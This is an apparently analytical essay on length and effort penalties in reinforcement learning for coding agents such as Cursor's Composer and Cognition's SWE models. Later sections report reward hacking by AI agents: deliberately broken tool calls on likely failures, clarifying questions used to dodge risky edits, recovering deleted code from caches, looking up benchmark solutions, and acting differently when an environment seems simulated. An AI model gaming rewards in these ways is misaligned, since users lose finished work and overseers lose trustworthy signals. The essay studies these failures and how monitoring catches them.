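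Tool use accounts for only part of the first Composer's speed. Cursor said the model generated text four times faster than similar models, but that figure doesn't measure how many tool calls it makes. AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer* (2025), based on a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, also describes fast generation and learned tool use as separate things. Cursor then scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pre-trained model to make the next version, which its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) presents as a balance of speed and intelligence.

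### The formula

Composer 2 followed in March 2026, and its technical report does give a formula. Cursor lowers each run's reward by a length penalty:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* is a single measure of effort, which Cursor calculates as a weighted combination of six quantities. Four are token counts: the model's thinking, its tool calls, the tools' output, and its final message. The other two are the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants *k* and *q* control the curvature. Cursor plots some example curves but does not publish the weights or constants it used in training.

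Take *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5 as an illustration. A run with *x* = 3 has a penalty of 2, and a run with *x* = 99 has a penalty of 18. The longer run took 33 times as much effort, but its penalty is only nine times as large. The slope of the curve gives the charge for a little more effort:

$$C'(x) = \frac{1}{(1+kx)^q}$$

The marginal penalty is 0.5 per unit at *x* = 3 and 0.1 at *x* = 99. It starts at 1 for any *k* and *q*. A larger *q* makes it fall further, and a larger *k* makes it fall sooner, because the total penalty is nearly linear while *x* is well below 1/*k*. The table keeps *k* at 1 and varies *q*.

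| *q* | Penalty at *x* = 3 | Penalty at *x* = 99 | Charge per unit at *x* = 3 | Charge per unit at *x* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| close to 1 | 1.39 | 4.61 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |

With *q* = 0 the penalty is simply *x*, so each additional unit adds the same amount. As *q* approaches 1, the formula approaches a logarithm, ln(1 + *kx*)/*k*. At exactly 1 it would divide by zero, so the training code would have to use the logarithm instead. Above 1, the penalty can never exceed 1/(*k*(*q* − 1)), however long the run gets. Cursor describes its penalty as increasing and concave, which fits any positive *q*.

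FrogNano's penalty is also logarithmic, but it begins only after a free allowance of tokens. Composer 2's formula has no allowance, and its penalty rises fastest over the first units of effort, so the agent has a reason to limit its effort even on a task that needs two calls.

### Why extra effort costs more on easy tasks

Cursor wanted the model to finish easy requests quickly but think longer about hard ones. The company argues that people feel each bit of extra effort by the agent more when a task needs only a few tool calls than when it might take hundreds.

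Keep *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, as before, and suppose an agent wastes five turns, each adding 1 to *x*. The waste adds 2 to the penalty in a run that would otherwise have ended at *x* = 3, but only about 0.5 in one that would have ended at *x* = 99.

The curve also makes it less likely that a run that gives up will score higher than a long run that succeeds. If success earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is weighted by 0.01, a penalty equal to *x* cancels the whole reward at *x* = 100. With the curve at *q* = 0.5, this doesn't happen until *x* = 2,600.

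Cursor does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. This also preserves the difference the curve creates between easy and hard tasks, which the division would largely remove. For example, suppose one group has two successful runs at *x* = 3 and *x* = 8, and another has two at *x* = 99 and *x* = 104. With the penalty again multiplied by 0.01, the rewards differ by 0.02 in the first group and by about 0.005 in the second. The advantages are then ±0.01 and about ±0.0025, so training pushes for efficiency about four times as hard on the easy task. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the advantages ±1 in both groups.

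However, the formula uses the length of a run as a stand-in for difficulty, and a run can be long because the agent did needless work. At *x* = 99, the next unit of effort adds 0.1 to the penalty, whether the agent is wasting effort on a trivial request or is in the middle of a difficult migration. Comparing runs within a group corrects some of this, because a run that solved the trivial request at *x* = 3 has a penalty 16 points lower. But if every run in the group does needless work, there is no efficient run to compare them with, and the pressure to improve is weak. EAPO would still treat the trivial request as easy, because it estimates difficulty from the share of runs that fail.

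Cursor also trained more often on harder tasks in later stages, identifying them by simple signs such as the number of turns and thinking tokens in their runs. These tasks fall on the flattest part of the penalty curve, so the average pressure to keep runs short probably eased as training went on.

A separate change to the algorithm may also have affected length, so any reduction in Composer 2's waste may not be due to the penalty alone. Standard GRPO averages each run's update over its tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one, which lets failures grow longer. Cursor removed this averaging because it biases the length of runs.

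### Parallel calls and the missing ablation

Cursor reports that length penalties of this kind enabled the model to learn particularly efficient behaviours, such as making several tool calls in parallel. The formula plausibly explains why. Reading six files in one turn, rather than one file per turn, saves five turns. If each turn adds 1 to *x*, the earlier arithmetic shows that this lowers the penalty by about 2 points in a short run and 0.5 in a long one. The incentive to work in parallel is therefore weakest in long runs, which have the most turns to save.

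Unlike Composer 2, FrogNano was penalized only for the tokens it wrote, and its final version made almost no parallel calls. This fits the idea that developers who want parallel calls should penalize turns. But the two agents differ in size, training tasks and harness, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The technical report, including its appendices, has no ablation of the penalty, so it does not compare the rate of parallel calls with and without it. Cursor's claim about parallel calls therefore rests on what its researchers saw during training. They were in a good position to see the effect, but outsiders cannot check how large it was, or whether the earlier Composers and the base model already made parallel calls.

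The benchmark results do not show whether the penalty hurt the agent's performance. On CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor started from. The full training recipe clearly produced a better agent, but a loss of two or three points from the penalty would not be visible in these scores.

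Cursor describes Composer 2's runs as comparable in length to those of other models. Its median cost per task was nevertheless similar to that of smaller models, or of larger models at low effort, so most of the saving must come from cheaper tokens. The penalty may still have shortened the runs, which might otherwise have been much longer, but Composer 2's low cost is not evidence that it did.

### Whether failed runs pay

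OTC and FrogNano apply their penalties only to successful runs. Cursor does not say whether Composer 2's penalty also applies to failed runs. The formula has no term for success, so read literally, it penalizes every run, but the training code could easily contain a condition that Cursor's report leaves out.

If the length penalty also applies to failed runs, a group in which every run fails would teach the agent to fail sooner. With the illustrative values and a multiplier of 0.01, failures at *x* = 3 and *x* = 99 would receive rewards of −0.02 and −0.18, giving the quick failure an advantage of +0.08. This advantage stays small because Cursor does not divide by the standard deviation. A single success reverses the incentive. If the run at *x* = 99 solves the task, its reward is 0.82 and its advantage is +0.42, while the quick failure's advantage is −0.42.

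The curve's shape is less helpful among failed runs. Ending a failed run at *x* = 3 instead of *x* = 8 reduces the penalty by four times as much as ending it at *x* = 99 instead of *x* = 104. The agent would therefore have the strongest incentive to give up almost immediately on a task that looks hopeless, before doing the searching that might have shown it was solvable.

Some developers leave runs that exceed the maximum length out of the update, so that the model learns nothing from them. Cursor saw no benefit from this in small trials and kept them in. If an unfinished run earns less reward than a finished one, as seems likely, the limit gives the agent another reason to be brief, besides the length penalty.

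Composer 2 seldom reaches the limit, because it can summarise its work and continue from the summary. Cursor gives the final reward to every token in the resulting chain, including the summaries, so training favours summaries that preserve what the agent needs later. In Cursor's experiments, this produced fewer errors than a separate prompt for compressing the context, and used significantly fewer tokens. A better summary may save the agent from searching again for something it has already found, which reduces tool use without making the agent skip needed work.

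### Reasoning in comments and other side effects

Cursor also used auxiliary rewards to shape the agent's behaviour. Some concerned coding style and communication, and others penalised poor use of the product's own tools, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The team watched the model during training and occasionally added a reward when an unwanted behaviour emerged, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or ceasing to use any tool but the terminal.

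A length penalty could produce all three of these faults, but Cursor does not say that it did. Its report also does not give the order in which the rewards and the faults appeared.

A model might lower the penalty by moving some of its reasoning from thinking tokens into code comments. The agent writes a comment by calling an edit tool, so the comment counts among the tokens in tool calls. The move therefore lowers the penalty only if Cursor gives tool-call tokens a smaller weight than thinking tokens. If tool-call tokens had a weight of 0.2 per thousand and thinking tokens a weight of 1, moving 1,000 tokens of reasoning into a comment would lower *x* by 0.8. If the weights were equal, the move would leave *x* unchanged at first, and the comment would add to *x* again, as tool output, each time the agent reopened the file.

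The model may have moved its reasoning into comments for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Comments do not change whether the tests pass, so a reward for passing tests does not discourage long ones. Reasoning immediately before a difficult line of code may also help the model write it correctly. And a comment stays in the file after the model has summarised its context, so it can serve as a note for later. These explanations are conjecture, as is the one based on the weights. Cursor could test that one by repeating the training with equal weights for the two kinds of token. If the reasoning still moved into comments, a difference in weights could not be the cause.

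Whatever the cause, reasoning in code comments is a nuisance for users, who have to delete it or leave it in. It can also mislead developers who track only thinking tokens, because a model that moves its reasoning into comments appears to think less while writing just as many tokens. Cursor's penalty counts both thinking and comment tokens, and one of its evaluations grades comments as well as code. Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of real users, which are another possible signal of the problem.

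The penalty gives an agent a clearer incentive to rely on the terminal, because packing several steps into one long shell command means it is penalised for fewer calls and turns. But an agent may also settle on the terminal because it can do almost anything there, and because training reinforces whatever works early on. Cognition's SWE-1.6 Preview also relied heavily on the terminal, which Cognition attributed to large-scale reinforcement learning in general. FrogNano, by contrast, relied less on the shell in the round that introduced its penalty. That penalty did not count calls or turns, so the result doesn't rule out Cursor's penalty as a cause, but it does show that an agent can become less dependent on the terminal while a length penalty is in force.

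Each update to a to-do list takes a call, so an agent can save effort by finishing the work without ticking off the item. Cursor gives this as an example of what it penalised but doesn't say that it emerged during training, and the agent could simply have forgotten to update the list during a long run. An agent can also avoid both the penalty for unfinished items and the calls needed to update them by never making a list. That is probably the best choice on a short task, but on a long one the list might have kept the agent from overlooking a requirement.

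### Composer 2.5: feedback at the faulty turn

A penalty for one bad call has little effect when it is part of a reward for the whole run. Suppose two of four runs solve a task. The clean one gets a reward of 1, the one with a single bad call gets 0.99, and the two failures get 0. The clean success then has an advantage of about +0.50 and the flawed one about +0.49. The algorithm applies that advantage to everything the model did in the run, so it reinforces the bad call almost as strongly as the calls that solved the task.

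In principle the small difference adds up over many groups. But runs also differ in hundreds of other ways, which easily affect the reward by much more than a hundredth of a point. Raising the penalty doesn't solve this, because a larger penalty would also discourage the good decisions in a run that contained one mistake.

Cursor tried a more direct method for Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that the final reward is a noisy guide to where something went wrong. In its example, an agent calls a tool that does not exist, receives a "Tool not found" error, then makes hundreds of valid calls and ends up with nearly the same reward as if it had made no mistake.

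The new method first locates the faulty turn. The training software inserts a short hint into the context at that point, in this case a reminder followed by a list of the available tools. It then computes how likely the model is to write each possible token with the hint present. The hint makes the missing tool less likely and a valid replacement more likely.

These new probabilities become the target for the same model without the hint. An extra term in the training objective measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), and training reduces it for that turn only. If the model would choose the missing tool 30% of the time without the hint and 1% of the time with it, training moves the 30% towards 1%. Ideally, the model ends up behaving as though it had seen the hint. The ordinary reward for the whole run still applies.

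The penalties that Ruan and colleagues apply to single turns make a faulty action less likely but don't show the model what it should have done, whereas a hint can do both.

The same precision could help reduce needless tool calls. When an agent opens a file for the second time, a hint that the contents are already in its context would discourage the repeated read without discouraging a final test run. A penalty on calls discourages both. Cursor says it applied the method to behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, but it doesn't mention needless calls.

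The method's corrections are only as good as the hints, because the extra term pulls the model towards what it would have done with the hint, whether or not that would have helped to solve the task. If a hint recommended reading two files together at a turn where the agent could learn the second file's name only from the first, training would teach the agent to guess file names. A reward for the final outcome might eventually correct the habit, but only as weakly as it corrects any other single mistake.

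It is hard to judge how much the feedback contributed to Composer 2.5. Cursor built the model on the same open base as Composer 2, so a different base can't explain the improvement, but it also used harder tasks and 25 times as many synthetic ones.

Some of those synthetic tasks led to reward hacking. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and the model in training has to rewrite it and pass the original tests. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these cases by using agents to monitor the training, and attributes them to the large-scale use of synthetic tasks. A length penalty would favour such shortcuts whenever recovering the old code took less effort than rewriting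 it, though Cursor does not suggest that this happened here.

### Effort calibration in later models

The Composer 2.5 post lists "effort calibration" among the improvements in the model's behaviour and adds that existing benchmarks do not capture it well. On a product page with the same title, Cursor says that the model works harder on long problems and responds quickly to simple ones. Composer 2's curve had the same stated purpose, but neither page says whether Cursor kept it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor followed the Composer 2 recipe for the new model. If so, Cursor probably trained Composer 2.5 with some form of the penalty.

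On version 3.2 of CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 56.1%, using an average of 14,286 tokens and 33 steps per task at a cost of $0.44. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked the model second for both time and cost per task. These figures suggest that the model is economical, but they do not show that it calibrates its effort to difficulty, because a model that spent the same moderate effort on every task could have the same average. Showing calibration would require separate figures for effort and success rate on easy and hard tasks.

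Cursor's next large model was Grok 4.5, which it trained with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. Elon Musk called it faster and more token-efficient than comparable models in a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor claims that it solves multistep tasks in under half the steps of comparable frontier models. A penalty on turns could reduce the number of steps, but so could more parallel calls, more work in each step, or fewer mistakes. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes reinforcement learning on problems that even frontier models fail, in environments that teach the model to investigate, recover from mistakes and verify its results. It mentions neither a length penalty nor effort calibration.

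SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) gives a small clue about the following version. Developers usually train a model to imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning, and SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 regenerate those examples "across reasoning efforts". This suggests that the model learned from demonstrations what low and high effort look like. An *effort level* is a setting that controls how much work the model spends on a task. It lets the user or the harness make the choice that Composer 2 had to make for itself.

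Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model's reinforcement learning run was longer than its predecessor's and favoured problems that take many hours, and that the model checks its results more carefully. At extra high effort, it used 90,268 tokens and 110 steps per task on CursorBench 4.1, at a cost of $10.19. The benchmark has changed since Composer 2.5 was tested, so comparing the two models' figures does not show how much of the increase comes from harder tasks and how much from the newer model doing more work on a given task. Cursor also says it will keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size. An efficiency penalty would make more commercial sense for those models.

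## Composer trained on live users: broken tool calls and avoided edits

Cursor applied Composer 2's length penalty in simulated coding sessions. It also trains Composer on the reactions of people who use the product, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). They report two cases in which the model learned to avoid a bad score instead of earning a good one. Cursor attributes neither case to an efficiency penalty, and the post mentions no such penalty in the live training. But when the reward scores only the work an agent does, the agent can avoid a bad score by doing less, and efficiency penalties can create the same incentive.

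### A new version every five hours

Cursor trains on real users because a developer is much harder to simulate than a developer's computer. In each training cycle, software in the editor records how people respond to the current version of the model. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, turns the responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that all or nearly all of the data comes from the version Cursor is updating.

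Cursor has not published the reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. Robinson (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement*, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one kind of feedback. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures that Cursor uses to test changes to its harness. The first is the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code changes still in the project after a fixed time. The second uses a language model to judge from the user's replies whether the user was satisfied. Cursor may well use similar measures in the reward, but it does not say so.

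Live training also gives the algorithm fewer runs of each task to compare. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs the model for Cursor during training, explains in the podcast that a simulated task can have 16 or 128 runs, while a live request has one. A failed live run gives a user bad code, whereas a failed simulated run only wastes some computing time. Cursor therefore trains the model in simulation until it is good enough that people want to use it, before improving it on live traffic.

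Cursor reports results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, which serves different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't include sample sizes, margins of error or an explanation for the drop in latency. It also doesn't specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

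### Broken tool calls

Cursor originally discarded runs that contained an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a negative reward.

Suppose a satisfied user gives a reward of +1 and a dissatisfied one −1, while a broken tool call always gives 0. If the model has a 20% chance of getting a task right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6 (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1), which is worse than the 0 from a broken call. With an 80% chance of success, the expected reward rises to +0.6, and the honest attempt is the better choice. The reward therefore favours broken calls only on tasks where the model is more likely to fail than succeed.

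Cursor says the model emitted broken calls "deliberately", but training can produce this behaviour without the model planning it. Training doesn't use discarded runs, so it never directly reinforces a broken call. But it does use the genuine attempts at hard tasks, most of which fail, and makes them less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely as genuine attempts become less likely.

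Discarding these runs also makes the training data look better than the product. Suppose 80 of 100 requests have an 80% chance of success and the other 20 have a 20% chance. If the model attempts them all, 68 users are satisfied on average, and the average reward is 0.36. If it breaks a call on each of the 20 hard requests and solves none, only 64 users are satisfied on average, but the average reward in the remaining data rises to 0.60.

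Cursor fixed the problem by keeping runs with broken calls and treating them as negative examples. If the penalty for a broken call is 1, the same as for any other failure, attempting the task properly is better whenever it has some chance of success. If the penalty is only 0.3, breaking a call still gives a higher expected reward on tasks with less than a 35% chance of success. Cursor does not give the value it used, or say how it discovered the behaviour or how common it was. According to Heule and Katz, Cursor also sorts failed calls by cause and raises an alert when errors of an expected kind rise well above the usual rate for that tool and model, which could catch such a case.

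Cursor's post doesn't say why it discarded these runs, but developers often have a fair reason to drop a run. For example, *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a widely used training method, tests training without responses that were cut off at the maximum length, because penalising them might teach the model that sound reasoning was wrong.

Experiments with such cut-off responses show that leaving runs out of training can change what a model learns. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on programming problems and varied the share of cut-off responses that they excluded. The more they excluded, the faster responses grew towards the length limit, and excluding 30% made them grow about as fast as excluding all of them. By contrast, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that counting cut-off responses as failures made the model use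 tokens more efficiently. Excluding cut-off responses let a model avoid a penalty by writing too much, much as Composer could avoid one by making a tool call that could not work. Neither paper studied agents with tools, but Composer and the models trained by Li and colleagues both drifted towards behaviour that was no longer penalised.

### Questions instead of edits

In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward, so Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because a question left no code to judge. With the same values as before, an edit with a 40% chance of satisfying the user has an expected reward of −0.2, compared with 0 for a question.

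A model won't necessarily stop working because it has a safe option worth 0, as Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, shows. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of Tab's reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. The expected reward of a suggestion is positive when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, so the model learns to make suggestions only above that threshold. With rewards of +1 and −1, the threshold for Composer's edits would be 50%. The editing rate would fall until the model asked about every edit below that threshold, then level off.

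Composer's editing rate did not settle in this way. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive from ever reversing, and that editing would fall steeply if left unchecked. They do not describe the quirk. One conjecture is that the algorithm compared each edit with the average edit across all requests and left questions out of the comparison. Suppose four equally common kinds of edit have a 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% chance of satisfying the user. Their expected rewards are 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4, with an average of 0.2. The two riskiest kinds fall below the average, so training discourages them and the model asks questions instead. The average of the remaining edits is then 0.6, which puts the 70% kind below average too. This continues until only the safest edits are left. Running each request several times would largely prevent this, because the algorithm could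 compare each risky edit with other attempts at the same request.

Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward function to stabilise the edit rate. The post does not say what the change was. Simply penalising questions would have made the model edit too eagerly, and Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous. Cursor has one evaluation of Composer 2 for ambiguous requests and another for questions the model should answer without changing the code. A model that never edited anything could do well on the second evaluation, so that evaluation alone cannot detect avoided edits.

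Cursor's pre-deployment evaluations could also miss a slow decline if they compare each version only with the previous one. If every update lowered the editing rate by 1% of its current value, no single drop would look like a significant regression. But with an update every five hours, the rate would fall to less than a quarter of its original level in 30 days.

### How avoidance can look like economy

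The next table shows how avoided edits could improve the usual measures. It assumes 60 routine requests and 40 risky ones. Routine edits take two minutes and persist 90% of the time, while risky edits take five minutes and persist 50%. In the last column, the model responds to half of the risky requests with a question, which takes half a minute.

| Measure | Edits on every request | Asks on 20 risky requests |
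|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 100 | 80 |
| Share of edits that persist | 74% | 80% |
| Edits that do not persist | 26 | 16 |
| Average response time | 3.2 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Edits that persist | 74 | 64 |

The first four rows could pass for a more economical and more careful agent. Only the last row shows that users got less finished work. (If they answer the questions and the agent then makes the edits, some of that work comes back, at the cost of another exchange.)

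These changes are in the same direction as Cursor's A/B results: edits that persist more often, probably fewer dissatisfied replies, and lower latency. Nothing suggests that Composer 1.5 achieved its gains by avoiding edits, but the three published figures are not enough to rule it out. The number of persistent edits per request would help. Cursor does not say whether either failure happened before, during or after the test.

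The results for Tab allow such a check. Tab was meant to make fewer suggestions, because unwanted ones distract people. Its new version made 21% fewer, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over similar traffic, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab mostly dropped suggestions that people would have rejected. In the table, by contrast, the model also dropped edits that people would have kept.

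A broken tool call could likewise lower latency and the number of tool calls if it ended the run. If the harness returned an error and the agent carried on, the run would take longer, and the user might still get an attempt at the task. Cursor doesn't say which happened. Heule and Katz consider latency, token efficiency and the number of tool calls useful indications of direction, but not measures of whether the agent did a good job.

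### What real users notice

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects responses and turns them into rewards. But they also argue that hacking is harder to get away with there. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while real users want to finish their work and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect alerts Cursor to a flaw in its training setup.

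Cassano says the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there to earn more reward. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the training environment and the real one.

Even so, Cursor has found hacks without help from users. Its monitoring agents caught Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code in simulated tasks. Robinson describes models that looked in a project's Git history or online for solutions to public benchmark tasks. To prevent this, Cursor removed the history and restricted network access.

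Users' objections were also not enough to correct the two live failures. Cursor threw away the runs with broken tool calls, along with any complaints that followed them. It credits its monitoring, not complaints, for the fix to the second failure, in which the agent asked clarifying questions instead of making edits. A user sees at once that the agent has made no edit, but a single clarifying question looks reasonable. The harm comes from how often the model asks, and each user sees only a small share of its questions.

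Users correct an agent most reliably when they can see the fault. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which the agent repeatedly changed the wrong setting of an animation without checking its assumptions. The user could see that the animation was still wrong and kept correcting the agent. A reward based on such replies would discourage this behaviour.

A shallow check is much harder to detect. An agent might run one test instead of the full suite, or overlook a rare case, and leave code that appears to work. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but the fault may not surface for weeks. Until then, the code stays in the project, which raises the Keep Rate. The user also moves on to the next feature, which Heule and Katz treat as a strong sign that the agent did its job.

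Suppose a full test run would catch a fault in 5% of edits, but users discover only one in ten of those faults soon enough to affect the reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, the test run raises the expected reward by 0.01 (0.05 × 0.1 × 2). If the extra wait turns one user in 200 from satisfied to dissatisfied, it cancels that gain. Users' impatience would then act as an unintended latency penalty. These numbers are invented, and Cursor has not reported that live training made Composer check its edits less thoroughly.

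Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours between replies from the user. It argues that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because people will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This should make missing work easier to notice. Users would still miss a skipped test unless they ran it themselves or the fault it would have caught appeared before the reward was assigned.

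## SWE-1.6 to SWE-2: from a length penalty to a price for each effort level

Cursor's live training had pushed its agent towards doing too little. Cognition had the opposite problem with an early version of its SWE-1.6 coding model, released in March 2026, which thought for too long and checked its work too often. Over the next six months the company added a length penalty, changed base models twice, and then introduced a cost penalty that varies with the effort level.

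### Wasted effort before any length penalty

SWE-1.6 Preview scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks. Baronio and colleagues liked that it learned to think harder and take more turns on difficult problems. But when they used it for their own work, it overthought, reasoned in loops and verified itself excessively. It also made calls one after another that could have run in parallel, and waited for long-running commands instead of running them in the background.

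Cognition had not yet introduced its length penalty, so the penalty cannot have caused these faults. They are roughly what one would expect from training that rewards success and charges nothing for effort. A second check sometimes rescues a failing run and rarely ruins a good one, so training has more reason to strengthen the habit than to weaken it, even if most of the checks are needless. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cognition's research lead, gives a sense of the scale. During one SWE-1.6 training run, the solve rate on internal tasks rose from 52% to 68% while the average number of thinking tokens doubled, from about 4,000 to about 8,000. (The summary garbles the models' names and does not say whether this run had a length penalty, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

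The Preview's preference for the terminal is more surprising, because it was a way to work efficiently. The model searched code with shell commands instead of the search tools in its harness. Baronio and colleagues explain that terminal commands are more expressive and let the model solve the task faster. A typical search tool takes a pattern and returns the matches, while one shell command can search for the pattern, skip the test folders, rank the files by number of matches and print the beginning of the top three. An agent with only simple tools would need several calls to do the same.

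Complex shell commands make it harder for the user to follow what the agent is doing, and the user has to keep approving them. An editor can safely let a search tool run without approval because the tool only reads files, but a shell command could delete them. A reward for passing tests doesn't measure this burden on the user, because the number of approvals doesn't change the test results.

The Preview relied on shell commands without any length penalty, so a penalty isn't needed to explain why an agent like Composer 2 comes to favour the terminal, though it may strengthen that tendency.

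Training without a length penalty also led the Preview to write fewer unnecessary unit tests and less unnecessary documentation than SWE-1.5. Baronio and colleagues saw it as an improvement, too, that the model explored the codebase and gathered context before writing code. Within a few months, users were complaining that a later Cognition model did too much exploring and context gathering.

### What the length penalty changed in SWE-1.6

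The finished SWE-1.6 followed in April. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing SWE 1.6* that the model performed about as well as the Preview on SWE-Bench Pro but made parallel calls more often, looped far less, and relied more on its own tools than on the terminal. They call the new length penalty "one contributing factor" and think it reduces overthinking and looping directly and encourages parallel calls indirectly. They do not give a formula for the penalty or say whether it counts tokens or turns, or whether it applies to failed runs.

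Cognition reports an ablation of its penalty, which Cursor did not do for Composer 2's. With the penalty, the number of turns stayed flat during training and the solve rate stayed similar. This is decent evidence that the penalty restrained the growth in turns without lowering the solve rate much on the tasks Cognition measured. However, the post gives the result only as a chart and one sentence, and "similar" could include a loss of a point or two.

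The ablation also covers only a small part of the improvement. Choudhury and colleagues do not report how often the agent looped, made parallel calls or used the terminal with and without the penalty. Their claim that the penalty encouraged parallel calls is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one if the penalty counts turns. If it counts only tokens the model writes, as FrogNano's does, parallel calls would reduce the penalty very little.

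The amount of work can also change while the number of turns stays flat. An agent that makes three calls per turn can read three times as many files in 40 turns as an agent that makes one. Some of SWE-1.6's gain may have come from doing the same exploration in fewer round trips, which would speed up the run without making it less thorough.

The decline in terminal use is the hardest change to attribute to the penalty. If shell commands solve tasks faster, penalising long runs should encourage their use, yet SWE-1.6 used them less. Choudhury and colleagues mention this decline separately, along with a reduction in other improper tool use, and do not say how they achieved it. One guess is that they penalised shell commands where a dedicated tool would do. Another is that parallel calls helped, because an agent that can send four simple searches in one turn has less need for one elaborate command.

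SWE-1.6 and the Preview share a pre-trained model, so a change of base can't explain the difference. But Cognition redid the post-training from scratch, this time aiming for a pleasant user experience as well as intelligence, and it may have made other, smaller changes besides adding the penalty.

### A baseline weighted by length

One such change may have been in how Cognition compares runs. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) mentions that the company has used a length-weighted reward baseline since SWE-1.6 and that it makes training significantly more stable. The baseline is the group average behind each run's advantage. Ordinarily every run counts equally in it, but in the usual length-weighted version a run counts in proportion to its length, *l*:

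$$b = \frac{\sum_i l_i\, r_i}{\sum_i l_i}$$

Suppose one run succeeds with 10,000 tokens and another fails with 40,000. The ordinary average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the algorithm applies the advantage to every token, it encourages 10,000 tokens and discourages 40,000 equally strongly, so the net effect is negative. The average weighted by token count is 0.2, which makes the advantages +0.8 and −0.2, and the 10,000 tokens at +0.8 exactly balance the 40,000 at −0.2.

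This is meant to make the updates less erratic when some runs are many times longer than others. It is not a length penalty, because a run's reward does not depend on its length. But it does affect how much each token of a long or short run contributes to the updates, so a developer who introduced it together with a penalty would need to hold it fixed to measure the penalty's effect.

### SWE-1.7 explores too much

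In July 2026 Cognition released SWE-1.7, which it said on X was built on Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cognition later described SWE-1.7 as "exceedingly careful". It explored the codebase thoroughly before editing, which improved its performance, but users complained that it explored too much and overthought simple tasks.

So a complaint much like the one about the Preview returned only three months after a release that had reduced the problem. The habit may have come from the new base model, or Cognition's training may have strengthened it. A habit that raises the average score can still be a nuisance on half the tasks. Reading twenty files before an edit might raise the chance of success by five percentage points on a change that affects the whole project, but by almost nothing when the user wants to rename a button. A reward that counts only success doesn't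 discourage the extra reading in the second case.

A penalty on effort would provide that reason, but the model also has to recognise which case it is in. If it can't, it will explore too much or too little in both cases, depending on the size of the penalty. This may be why Cognition says that SWE-2's gains in intelligence and efficiency are closely connected.

### SWE-2's price for effort

Cognition released SWE-2 in September 2026. Users can run it at medium, high or max effort, and Cognition trained all the levels in a single reinforcement learning run with the reward

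$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

*S* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, *C* is the cost of the run, and λ is the weight that the reward gives to cost at effort level *e*. For example, if λ is 0.02 per dollar, spending another $2 lowers the reward by 0.04, so it raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success by more than four percentage points. If λ is 0.005, the threshold is one point.

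In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, a survey of such training methods, Raschka explains that developers typically indicate which length penalty applies by putting the effort level in the prompt during training. Runs labelled "low" incur a large penalty for length and runs labelled "high" a small one or none, so the model learns to associate each label with a certain amount of work. Adding the label to the prompt of a model that wasn't trained this way would not have the same effect.

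### Why the price follows the slope

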